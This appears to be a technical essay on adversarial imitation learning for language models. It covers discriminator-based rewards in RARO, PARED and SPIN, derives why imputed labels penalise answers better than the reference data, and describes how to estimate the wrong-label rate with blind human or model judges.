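In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) wanted to train models to reason on tasks without a *verifier*, a check of correctness that doesn't depend on the wording of the expert's answer. Each of their demonstrations is a question and an expert's answer, without the reasoning behind it. Supervised fine-tuning on such data teaches the model to answer straight away. In principle, one could instead raise the total probability of the expert's answer across all the lines of reasoning that might lead to it, but there are far too many to add up.

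They instead look for a reward $r$ with the property that the best policy under it, given a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, makes the expert's answers as likely as possible. The direction in which to change the reward is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla r\big]\Big),$$

so training raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of the policy's. The goal is likelihood, and quality enters only through the expectation that experts answer well.

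In RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), a single language model plays both the policy and the discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call the critic. As the policy, it reasons and then answers. As the critic, it sees the question and two final answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, reasons about them, and outputs "1", "2" or "tie". Reinforcement learning trains both roles together, with these rewards:

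| Critic's output | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| A tie | 0.55 (0.5 for poetry) | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

For mathematics, the critic's instructions are to determine which answer is correct, and for poetry, to compare two poems as a professor of creative writing. But the critic's reward depends only on whether it picks the expert's answer, so it gets no reward for picking the policy's answer, even when that answer is better.

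The tie reward sets how confident the critic should be before naming an answer as the expert's. If the critic assigns probability $p$ to the first answer being the expert's, naming that answer earns $p$ on average, while a tie earns 0.55 for certain. Guessing therefore earns more on average only when the critic's confidence is above 55%. Two identical answers leave the critic at 50%, so it should call a tie. In the poetry setting, a guess never earns less than a tie on average, so the critic should act on even the faintest clue to authorship.

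Ties also help the policy. When two answers are equally good, a tie gives the policy a steady reward of 0.6. Without ties, the critic would have to pick one, and the policy would receive 0 or 1 at random.

Even with the tie reward, the critic is not a neutral judge of quality. Suppose it can always tell which answer is better but has no other clue to authorship, and the policy's answer is better in a share $w$ of the pairs. If the critic always picks the better answer as the expert's, it earns $1-w$ on average. Once $w$ exceeds 45%, it would earn more by calling every pair a tie, and still more by finding a stylistic feature that identifies the expert's answer.

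This problem can't arise in two of the three tasks. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, and Cai and colleagues removed every puzzle it failed to solve. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The expert's answer is correct in both tasks, so the policy's answer can match it but never beat it. A wrong answer is also the clearest sign that the policy wrote it, so rewarding the critic for recognising the source mostly rewards it for checking the mathematics.

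The table below gives accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often the model's poem beats the human's. Iterative DPO trains on imputed pairs in rounds, much as SPIN does, and the table shows its best round.

| Task and model size | Starting model | Fine-tuning | Iterative DPO | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
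| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

RARO comes close to the verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer is easy, but falls further behind on DeepMath, where checking can mean solving the problem again. RARO's advantage over fine-tuning seems to come largely from reasoning. The fine-tuned Countdown model scores 40.7% regardless of how many tokens it can use, while RARO's score rises from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. Iterative DPO relies on the same ranking premise but leaves the larger DeepMath model worse than it started. However, it began from the fine-tuned model, which had learned to answer directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic.

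Cai and colleagues also removed RARO's components one at a time, using the smaller model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without the tie option, to 36.9% with a critic that sees only one answer, and to 35.9% with a critic that doesn't reason. It fell furthest, to 35.4%, when they stopped showing the critic the policy's older answers. In that run, the policy appeared to cycle through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, until the critic labeled everything a tie.

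Each of these figures has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the drop of 2.7 points without ties could easily be noise. Ties were common, though, and settled at around 70% of the critic's outputs. Since the final policy solved only 41.3% of the test problems, many of those ties probably went to wrong answers, and each tie earned the policy a reward of 0.6.

Poetry is the only one of the three tasks with human demonstrations, about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each poem, and in testing it judged the trained model's poem better than the published one in a quarter of comparisons. If GPT-5 is right, the imputed label, which says the human poem is better, is wrong for those pairs, and a critic that always picks the human poem still earns the full reward. Training was also less stable than in mathematics, with the rewards for both roles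 swinging up and down.

### PARED: a score built from eight features

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), which Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) present in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, uses a much simpler discriminator. It reduces every answer to eight numbers:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored from 1 to 10 by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model
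- the shares of five topics, which a standard text-analysis method finds automatically
- length in tokens

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The reward for an answer is $\log D$. A developer can read the coefficients to see what raises the reward.

The features also determine what the policy can learn from the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues show that the best discriminator of this form outputs 50% for everything exactly when the demonstrations and the policy's answers have the same averages for all 44 terms. The policy's answers could still differ from the demonstrations in any other respect, such as factual accuracy that the helpfulness score misses, without affecting its reward.

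Despite the paper's title, its demonstrations come from GPT-5.1. The model answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, and each audience has its own discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare its answers with those of the original model. These are its win rates, leaving out ties:

| Training | From the original model | After fine-tuning on the demonstrations |
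|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | – |
| DPO on imputed pairs | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reward for helpfulness and harmlessness alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED added to fine-tuning but did not replace it. It had access to the same two quality scores as the direct reward, so its lead after fine-tuning suggests that the demonstrations also helped by showing how to balance those scores against each other and against length. But the ranking reversed with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the direct reward reached 75.9% after fine-tuning and PARED reached 61.8%. Fine-tuning alone had left that model at 50.1%, no better than it started, so imitating GPT-5.1 helped it less.

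### Recognising the source and judging the answer

Before training any policy this way, Wiliński and colleagues measured how well the discriminators separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random demonstration scores higher than a random GPT-OSS-20B answer, was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children. Guessing would give 0.5.

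They then sampled 16 answers per prompt from the smaller model and picked the one with the highest score. It beat a randomly chosen one of the other 15 in 58.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The win rate was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, and the adult result is within the margin of error of no benefit.

Wiliński and colleagues point out that the first test uses the score to compare answers from different authors, while all 16 candidates in the second have the same author. They also found that the candidates were rather similar, which would have limited the gain from any method of choosing among them.

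A discriminator can be good at telling demonstrations from the model's answers without being any good at picking the better answer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90% of demonstrations and 10% of the model's answers end with a question to the user, and that the question doesn't affect quality. A discriminator that checks only for the question has an AUC of 0.90. Among 16 independent answers from the model, at least one ends with a question 81% of the time, and the discriminator picks one that does. That answer is no better than the others, so its win rate against them is 50%.

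One of the paper's control experiments suggests that authorship accounts for much of the separation. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions for demonstrations and one with neutral instructions, the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 for GPT-5.1 against the smaller model. The demonstration instructions, which tell GPT-5.1 to suit the audience, therefore explain less than half of the 0.875 AUC's distance from 0.5. Some of the remainder may be real quality, since GPT-5.1 is the stronger model, but this experiment can't separate quality from style.

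RARO's critic can also choose among several answers from the same model. Cai and colleagues used it to judge knockout tournaments between 16 answers from the 7-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, but the win rate against human poems stayed at 25.0%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the poetry win rate rose from 17.2% to 21.9%. A critic that has learned to check mathematics can apply the skill to any two answers, but knowing what distinguishes published poems from the model's is less useful for choosing between two of the model's own.

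The same concern led Fanconi and colleagues to stop labelling text purely by its source. They argue that marking all expert text as positive and all policy text as negative teaches the discriminator to recognise style rather than sound reasoning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) makes a similar point about GAIL, whose learned rewards work for matching the expert's behaviour but may not correspond to a true reward.

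### When the discriminator stays frozen

Freezing the discriminator can turn a minor feature into the policy's main source of reward. Wiliński and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Qwen model against a discriminator fitted once at the start. The discriminator for adults had a coefficient of +2.57 on length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, and +2.75 on length squared. Because both are positive, these terms keep rising as an answer gets longer, even past the demonstrations' average of 532 tokens.

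During training, the policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. For adults, the discriminator's two length terms alone multiply its odds of "expert" by about ten over that range. By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the discriminator nearly always scored the policy's answers above the demonstrations. But the policy's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, well below the 79.0% of the fine-tuned model it had started from, so the low AUC did not mean that the policy had far surpassed GPT-5.1.

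The standard version of PARED refits the discriminator before each policy update and gives half the weight to recent data. With this version, answers grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54 and the win rate reached 85.8%. In direct comparisons, this policy beat the one trained with the frozen discriminator 84.2% of the time.

Refitting mattered much less in the other conditions. When the policy started from the original model, the frozen discriminator didn't cause the same runaway growth, and the win rates were 67.0% with a frozen discriminator and 72.1% with a refitted one. Removing length from the features also solved the problem, with win rates after fine-tuning of 83.7% frozen and 84.6% refitted. A frozen discriminator can therefore work if the policy can't easily use any of its features to raise the score without improving the answer, but developers may not know in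 advance which features allow this. Full text contains many more such features than PARED's eight numbers.

Refitting the discriminator can also penalize improvements, because it corrects any departure from the demonstrations. Suppose the policy's answers became more helpful than GPT-5.1's but matched them in everything else. A high helpfulness score would then be evidence that the policy wrote the answer, so the next refit would lower the reward for high helpfulness. A frozen discriminator that had learned to reward helpfulness would keep doing so, just as the one in the experiment kept rewarding length.

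## What the labels teach once the model is better than the data

A short derivation shows exactly how heavily an ideal discriminator, refitted at every step, penalises an improvement.

### The ideal discriminator

Take a single prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a human gives answer $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the policy gives it. With equal numbers of human and policy answers in training, answer $y$ adds

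$$-\,p(y)\log D(y)\;-\;q(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

to the GAIL discriminator's loss. This is lowest when $p(y)/D(y) = q(y)/(1-D(y))$, which gives

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) proved this for the image-generation method that GAIL later adapted to behaviour. The formula is the share of copies of $y$ that came from humans. If a training set contains 90 copies of an answer and humans wrote 20 of them, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.22. A discriminator that could also judge quality perfectly would output the same number, because its loss depends only on how well it guesses the source.

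The AIRL conversion from the previous section, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, then simplifies to

$$r(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

SPIN's score also converges to this log-ratio reward. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that the reward's average over the policy's own answers is $-D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. This average is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the policy gives every answer exactly as often as humans do.

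### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with qualities of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Humans mostly give the 0.7 answer, and the policy mostly gives the 1.0 answer.

| Quality | Human probability $p$ | Policy probability $q$ | Ideal $D$ | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 | −1.25 |

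The policy's answers have a mean quality of 0.895, compared with 0.70 for human answers. Yet the best answer gets the lowest reward because the policy gives it 3.5 times as often as humans do. The highest reward goes to the worst answer.

The formula doesn't include quality, so swapping the qualities of the first and last rows would leave every reward unchanged. The policy's mean quality would then be 0.505, and the same rewards would steer it toward higher quality.

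GAIL's conversion and $\log D$ rank the three answers in the same order, since both rise with $D$. Chirra and colleagues list one exception, FAIRL, whose reward is $-r e^{r}$, where $r$ is the log-ratio reward. This reward is highest when the policy gives an answer about 2.7 times as often as the expert. In the example, the rewards are −5.55, −2.10 and 0.36, which is the right order. But FAIRL doesn't measure quality any more than the others do, so if the qualities were swapped, it would give the worst answer the highest reward.

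Imputed pairs have the same effect without a discriminator. If a script draws one human answer and one policy answer independently, the human answer is better in 9% of pairs, the two are equally good in 30%, and the policy answer is better in 61%. The 61% is the *wrong-label rate*, the share of imputed pairs in which the rejected answer is the better one.

When a pair has one best answer and one middling answer, the middling answer is the chosen one 89% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits that percentage by scoring the middling answer 2.13 points higher, which equals the gap between their log-ratio rewards in the table.

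At $\lambda = 1$, SPIN's ideal update lowers the policy's mean quality from 0.895 to 0.70 in one round. At $\lambda = 2$, quality falls more slowly, to about 0.795 after one round, 0.744 after two and 0.721 after three. At $\lambda = 0.1$, which Chen and colleagues mostly used, the ideal update overshoots so far that the policy gives the worst answer 97% of the time and its mean quality drops to 0.41, though real training stops well short of that.

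### Before, at and after parity

*Parity* is the point at which policy samples are on average as good as the reference data, and *overtaking* means passing it.

While the model is much worse than the data, most of what it does more often than the data is wrong, so the labels mostly penalise mistakes. As it improves, more of the rejected answers are as good as the chosen ones. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies SPIN to spreadsheet formulas, which a program can run and check. At the start, 71.4% of the model's formulas were identical to the reference formula, and 83.9% gave the same result. Later in training, these figures were 76.1% and 88.3%. Assuming that identical formulas always give identical results, the share of *differing* formulas that still gave the same result as the reference rose from 44% to 51%. The model can learn only from pairs that differ, and in about half of those, the label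 preferred one formula over another that gave the same result.

Over the same period, accuracy on a second set of spreadsheets rose from 63.4% to 69.1% in four rounds and then stayed around 69%. These measurements treat the reference as correct, so they cannot detect when the model's formula is better.

The training signal doesn't vanish when the model matches the humans' mean quality, because two distributions can have the same mean and still differ. Suppose the policy in the example gives the three answers with probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Its mean is 0.70, the same as the humans'. The log-ratio rewards are −0.56, 0.69 and −0.56, so training moves the policy away from the best and worst answers equally. After an ideal update at $\lambda = 1$, the mean is still 0.70, but the chance that at least one of four samples is the best answer has fallen from 82% to 59%, which hurts a developer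 who plans to sample several answers and keep the best.

If the policy matches the human distribution exactly, the labels are right in 28% of pairs and wrong in 28%, the other 44% are ties, and the updates cancel on average. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang and colleagues argue that this stage is more dangerous than the cancelling updates suggest, because once the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, SPIN's loss no longer depends on the policy, so any policy minimises it.

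That is true of a pair with two identical texts. But a policy can match the data's frequencies while most pairs still contain different texts. The loss then rises if the policy starts to favour one answer over another. It is flat only if each prompt has a single answer. In *SPACE*, Wang and colleagues report that performance falls in practice after peaking, both for SPIN and for two variants with other pairwise losses. Noise from finite batches may contribute, since it matters more when little signal is left.

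Imputed labels alone would not normally make a policy better than the data, since they pull it towards the data whether it is better or worse. The extra quality must come from another source, such as a stronger starting model or reinforcement learning with a verifier. The dataset may also have weak answers to some prompts. A policy can be worse than the data on average but better on a third of the prompts, and on those prompts the labels already make it worse.

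The signal also gets worse as the policy improves. If the policy in the example always gave the best answer, 80% of the labels would be wrong and the other 20% would be ties. The best answer's reward would fall from −1.25 to −1.61.

### Discriminators that cannot judge quality

Real discriminators fall short of the ideal. One too weak to recognise the best answers may still penalise them, depending on which traits it can detect. A discriminator that can detect only one trait learns the same ratio as before, but for the trait, which is the share of texts with that trait written by humans.

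Suppose the discriminator in the example can detect only whether an answer is long or short. If length is unrelated to quality, training changes the length of the policy's answers but not their mean quality. But suppose the best answers are all long, because they show their working, and the middling and bad ones are all short. Humans then write long answers 20% of the time and the policy 70% of the time. A long answer gets a reward of −1.25, exactly the penalty that the ideal discriminator gave the best answer, and a short one gets 0.98. One ideal update at $\lambda = 1$ lowers mean quality to 0.72, so a discriminator that detects only length does almost as much damage as the ideal one.

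In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair programs, using 22,000 human bug fixes as demonstrations. When the discriminator's reward was the only one, the model learned to make small edits, as humans do, but its fixes did not become more accurate. The size of an edit can be seen directly in the demonstrations, but whether a fix is correct has to be worked out.

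A likelihood signal can favour bad answers even without a discriminator between the policy and the data. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and is rewarded according to a teacher model's probabilities. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorts a student's initial answers into ten groups by this reward. In one setup, answers in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct. With a student from the Qwen3-4B family, the pattern reversed, and some of the most highly rewarded answers were far too long and mechanically repetitive. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

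### Freezing the discriminator

A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding the features that distinguished human data from the early policy's output, so it can push the policy to show those features more strongly than the human data does, which may make the output better or worse.

Suppose the policy in the example began weak, giving the three answers with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, for a mean quality of 0.58. An ideal discriminator fitted at that point gives log-ratio rewards of −0.92, 0.41 and 0.69. The best answer now gets the highest reward, because humans give it twice as often as the early policy does. If the developer freezes these rewards and trains with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1$ towards the starting policy, the policy ends up matching the human distribution exactly. At $\beta = 0.1$ it moves well past the human distribution, giving the best answer 82% of the time and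 reaching a mean quality of 0.945. If the developer then refitted the discriminator and continued training, the policy would move back towards the human mean of 0.70.

This worked because the weak policy differed from humans mainly in giving fewer good answers. When the difference is length, a frozen discriminator amplifies it, as in PARED. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, saw the same thing when they used GAD to imitate GPT-5-Chat. They trained a discriminator for two epochs on the outputs of a fine-tuned student, froze it, and used it as the reward. After around 300 steps, the student's answers had grown to as many as 1,300 tokens and no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator trained alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

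The formula also has no value for an answer that neither humans nor the early policy ever gave, because $p$ and $q$ are both zero. The reward for such an answer therefore depends on how the discriminator network happens to generalise. A frozen discriminator never learns more about these answers, while a refitted one learns that they come from the policy.

### Whether the reference data is a ceiling

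The ceiling that Chen and colleagues describe holds for the ideal version of these methods, which requires a policy flexible enough to match the data, fresh samples, a discriminator or score that detects every difference, and training that runs until it converges. Relaxing any of these conditions can leave the policy better than the data. In the example, a frozen model that already has the better distribution would keep the mean at about 0.795 indefinitely with DITTO's type of penalty at $\lambda = 1$.

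GAD's results are consistent with a student matching its teacher, but are weak evidence that it went beyond. The student, which had 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on the main test set against its teacher's 51.7, and was also slightly ahead on the other three test sets. However, GPT-4o's scores differed little between the models, and the student had scored 50.0 before any distillation. Chi and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the highest score, subject to a limit on length.

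A policy can also end up far below the ceiling. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. Otherwise, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or fail in a way that looks nearly the same as the human's failures. By most measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time.

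The log-ratio reward also ranks failure above slow success. Humans never stack slowly, so $p$ is zero for a slow success and its reward is minus infinity. Humans do fail 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails gets a reward of $\log 0.05$, or about −3.0. The slow robot hasn't overtaken the human, since it is slower and no more reliable. The labels can therefore be badly wrong on particular answers before parity, whenever the policy succeeds in a way unlike a human's.

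A distance measure that treated slow and fast stacking as almost the same would solve the robot's problem. For text, though, someone would have to decide which differences are small, which is close to judging quality directly. Christiano falls back on maximisation, either by inferring the goal behind the demonstrations or by having a rater score how well the AI reproduces the intended behaviour.

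*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* considers an AI that can't solve a puzzle the way a human would, and is rewarded for solving it but penalized for straying from an imitation of the human. A strict penalty keeps the AI from solving the puzzle, because the imitation almost never solves it. Loosening the penalty allows solutions, but with little guarantee that they are humanlike.

### Asking the human to meet the model halfway

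In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes changing the demonstrations. The setup has a human called Hugh, an AI called Arthur and a discriminator called Eva. Arthur tries to pass as Hugh, as in GAIL. Hugh also tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task. In the block example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds. Slow stacking would then be common among the demonstrations, and Eva would have no reason to penalise it.

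Hugh's demonstrations could be laborious because he needs to know what Eva is looking for. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano notes that Eva could settle on a classifier before Hugh acts, so that Hugh would have to study only that classifier rather than everything Eva might learn. The essay suggests that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks for imitation learning.

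The method can train Arthur on a task only if both he and Hugh can do it in ways that Eva can't tell apart. Christiano calls this the "intersection" of their abilities, and it can be much smaller than what either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move. Meeting halfway therefore helps with good answers that humans could give but usually don't, though not with a mathematical proof that no available human could write.

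Christiano's answer to that limit is to have the AI imitate a human who works with other AI systems. In the notation above, this raises $p$ for the better answers, so the labels stay useful for longer, until the policy becomes better than the assisted human too.

### Beating the sources by averaging out their errors

Models trained only to imitate people sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating. They gave the models the moves as text, without a board or the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500.

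The improvement appeared only when Zhang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the model's most likely outputs. They prove that lowering it is necessary in their setting, where every expert contributes equally to every position. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 plays like an expert picked at random for each move, so its expected reward is the experts' average, which can't exceed the best expert's. At a temperature near zero, it plays the experts' most common move, which avoids individual players' blunders if different players make different ones.

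For the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that were a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This improved the chances of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions.

Voting helps only if the most common answer is better than the best expert's average. It would not help in the three-answer example, where the most common human answer has quality 0.7 and the human mean is also 0.70. If humans instead gave the answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, their mean would be 0.745 and the vote would always pick the best answer. In the chess experiments, the model trained on players up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in those players' moves, which leaves fewer independent errors to cancel. They also stress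 that the effect comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions humans couldn't.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested this and two other routes with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors on the rest, a model trained on their texts answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero.

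A model can also outperform individual experts through selection, which works when experts write mostly about what they know. The model can then answer legal questions as lawyers do and medical questions as doctors do, which makes it better overall than any one of them. But the dataset as a whole is also better than any one expert, because lawyers already wrote most of its legal answers. Selection therefore doesn't take the model past the quality of the reference data.

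The last route is generalisation, in which the model combines facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could. The training data contains no answers to those questions. If a developer collected demonstrations from the experts, the demonstrations would be wrong, and imputed labels would rank the model's correct answers below them.

Imputed labels can also undo the benefit of voting if the developer lowers the temperature during training. In the modified example, 40% of humans give the best answer, while a policy sampled at temperature zero gives it every time. The answer's log-ratio reward is therefore $\log 0.4$, or −0.92, and a refitted discriminator penalises the policy for its consistency. The developer can keep the benefit by sampling at temperature 1 throughout training and lowering the temperature only at deployment.

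### If the aim was only ever to imitate

None of this is a defect if the developer wants the model to copy the data. Someone who wants emails in their own style, for example, does not need a policy that writes better ones. Goodfellow and colleagues present exact recovery of the data distribution as the unique solution to their game.

But many developers use these methods to get better answers, and judge the methods by measures such as SPIN's mathematics scores or RARO's win rate against human poems. A method can raise such scores while the data is better than the policy, but its objective stays the same once the data is no longer better. Applying it to a policy that has already reached 0.895 by other means would train the policy back towards 0.70.

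Some people might accept that drawback for the sake of safety, because a copycat, as Christiano describes it, "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out elaborate schemes that no human would attempt. But its overall record can still be one that no human would have, because it can always take an action that the human takes only sometimes. Christiano's robot fails every time at a task on which the human fails 5% of the time.

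## How to tell whether the model has passed its reference data

Unlike the three-answer example, real training data has no quality score for each answer, so a developer who wants to check whether the imputed labels still hold needs judges to compare the answers in some of the pairs. A few hundred comparisons are often enough, because the developer only needs to estimate the wrong-label rate.

### Estimating the wrong-label rate

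1. Pick prompts at random from those the script is about to label. Sample one answer to each from the current policy, using the same temperature and other settings as in training.
2. Pair each sample with the demonstration for that prompt. Remove names and other marks of the source, and don't tell the judges where either answer came from.
3. Show each pair in both orders, to different judges if the judges are people.
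4. Let the judges call a tie.
5. Sort the prompts into types before anyone judges them, and work out the rate for each type as well as overall.
6. Repeat with fresh samples as training goes on.

Hiding the source matters because people rate a text differently once they know who wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on poetry. When readers didn't know the source, they gave AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and human poems 4.18. Telling readers that a named poet, rather than an AI, had written a poem raised its rating by 0.81 points, which is most of that gap. Readers who weren't told still guessed, and each extra point in a poem's rating went with a chance 11.5 percentage points higher that the reader would then attribute it to a human. It's worth asking judges to guess the source after they give their verdict, to see whether the guess and the verdict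 are related.

The order of the answers can matter even more, at least when the judges are language models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed several models' choices between human and machine descriptions of the same item. Order alone decided 40% of the items in the typical run and 84% in the worst. A verdict that flips with the order shows no preference for either text, so the developer should count it as a tie.

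How ties are counted can change the conclusion. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), research assistants compared GPT-3.5's abstracts of scientific papers with the original abstracts. They preferred GPT-3.5's abstract 114 times and the original 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. GPT-3.5 therefore won 46% of all comparisons, which is the wrong-label rate, and 53% of those that weren't ties. It did at least as well as the human in 60% of all comparisons.

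The wrong-label rate also doesn't show whether the policy has reached parity, because parity depends on average quality. A policy that wins 60% of pairs by one point and loses 40% by three points is 0.6 points worse on average than the reference data. Asking judges how large each difference is would reveal this.

### How many comparisons it takes

If the true wrong-label rate is $w$ and the developer collects one verdict on each of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. For a margin of $m$, the developer therefore needs

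$$n = \frac{1.96^2\; w(1-w)}{m^2}.$$

| Margin of error | Pairs needed if $w$ is near 50% | Pairs needed if $w$ is near 20% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 62 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 246 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 683 |

These numbers apply to each estimate separately. A developer who wants ±5 points for each of five types of prompt needs up to 1,925 pairs. Comparing two checkpoints also takes more pairs, because the difference between two independent estimates with margins of ±5 points has a margin of about ±7 points. A rise from 30% to 35% could be noise. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints usually narrows this margin.

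Adding pairs improves precision more than adding judges per pair. Suppose five people judge each of 200 pairs, and two people's verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4. Those 1,000 verdicts give the same precision as $1000/(1+4\times 0.4)$, or about 385, independent ones. Collecting one verdict on each of 385 pairs would therefore be as precise, with much less work.

The margin of error doesn't cover mistakes by the judges. If the true rate is $w$ and a judge picks the worse answer with probability $e$, the observed rate is $w(1-e)+(1-w)e$. With $w = 10\%$ and $e = 20\%$, the judges would report 26%, however many pairs they saw. Such errors pull the estimate towards 50%, which understates both a weak model's deficit and a strong model's lead. A majority vote of three independent judges would bring the 26% down to 18%, which is the main reason to collect more than one verdict per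 pair.

### Why the average is not enough

In the published version of their study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked people to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a human and one by GPT-4. People chose GPT-4's version for 36% of products, 61% of papers and 58% of films. The average of the three is 52%, which looks like parity. But a script that marked every human description as better would be right about most of the products and wrong about most of the papers. Training on those labels could improve the policy's product descriptions and spoil its abstracts while its average score stayed flat. (Only six people judged each kind of text, so the percentages are rough.)

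Whether a model outperforms people can also vary within a single kind of task. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writers with graduate training in fiction with language models at imitating 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. For 30 of the authors, the study also tested a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's complete works. In blind comparisons, readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing more than half the time for 28 of those 30. Its win rate was 67% for the median author, but below 58% for a quarter of them. Compared with prompting alone, fine-tuning changed the model's win rate by −14 to +46 percentage points, depending on the author.

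Choosing the prompt types before judging reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern. If a developer splits the prompts into 20 types that are all at parity, about one of them will appear to differ from parity at the usual 95% level. It is worth checking a surprising result for one type on a second sample before acting on it.

### Human judges

Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited two groups of readers: the 28 trained writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They report the results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the underlying shares. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. In a two-way choice, one is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 0.13 means odds of 0.36, or a win rate of about 26%. Converted this way, the AI's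 win rates for writing quality are:

| Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 26% | 58% |
| General public | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers would mostly agree with labels that favour the human text over the prompted models' output, while the public would mostly disagree. The two groups seem to look for different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which uses the same experimental design, lay judges mostly explained their choices by flow, organisation and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. Which group should judge depends on whom the developer wants the model to write for.

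The trained writers also agreed with each other more than the public did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained writers scored 0.41 when comparing the quality of prompted and human text, and the public scored 0.08. The public's 57% therefore fairly describes the crowd's overall preference, but it is weak evidence of which text is better in any given pair.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon had three trained writers judge each pair and took the majority vote. The human text won 82.7% of the time against the prompted models. This is consistent with the 74% for individual verdicts, because three independent judges who each chose the human text 74% of the time would produce a human majority in 83% of pairs.

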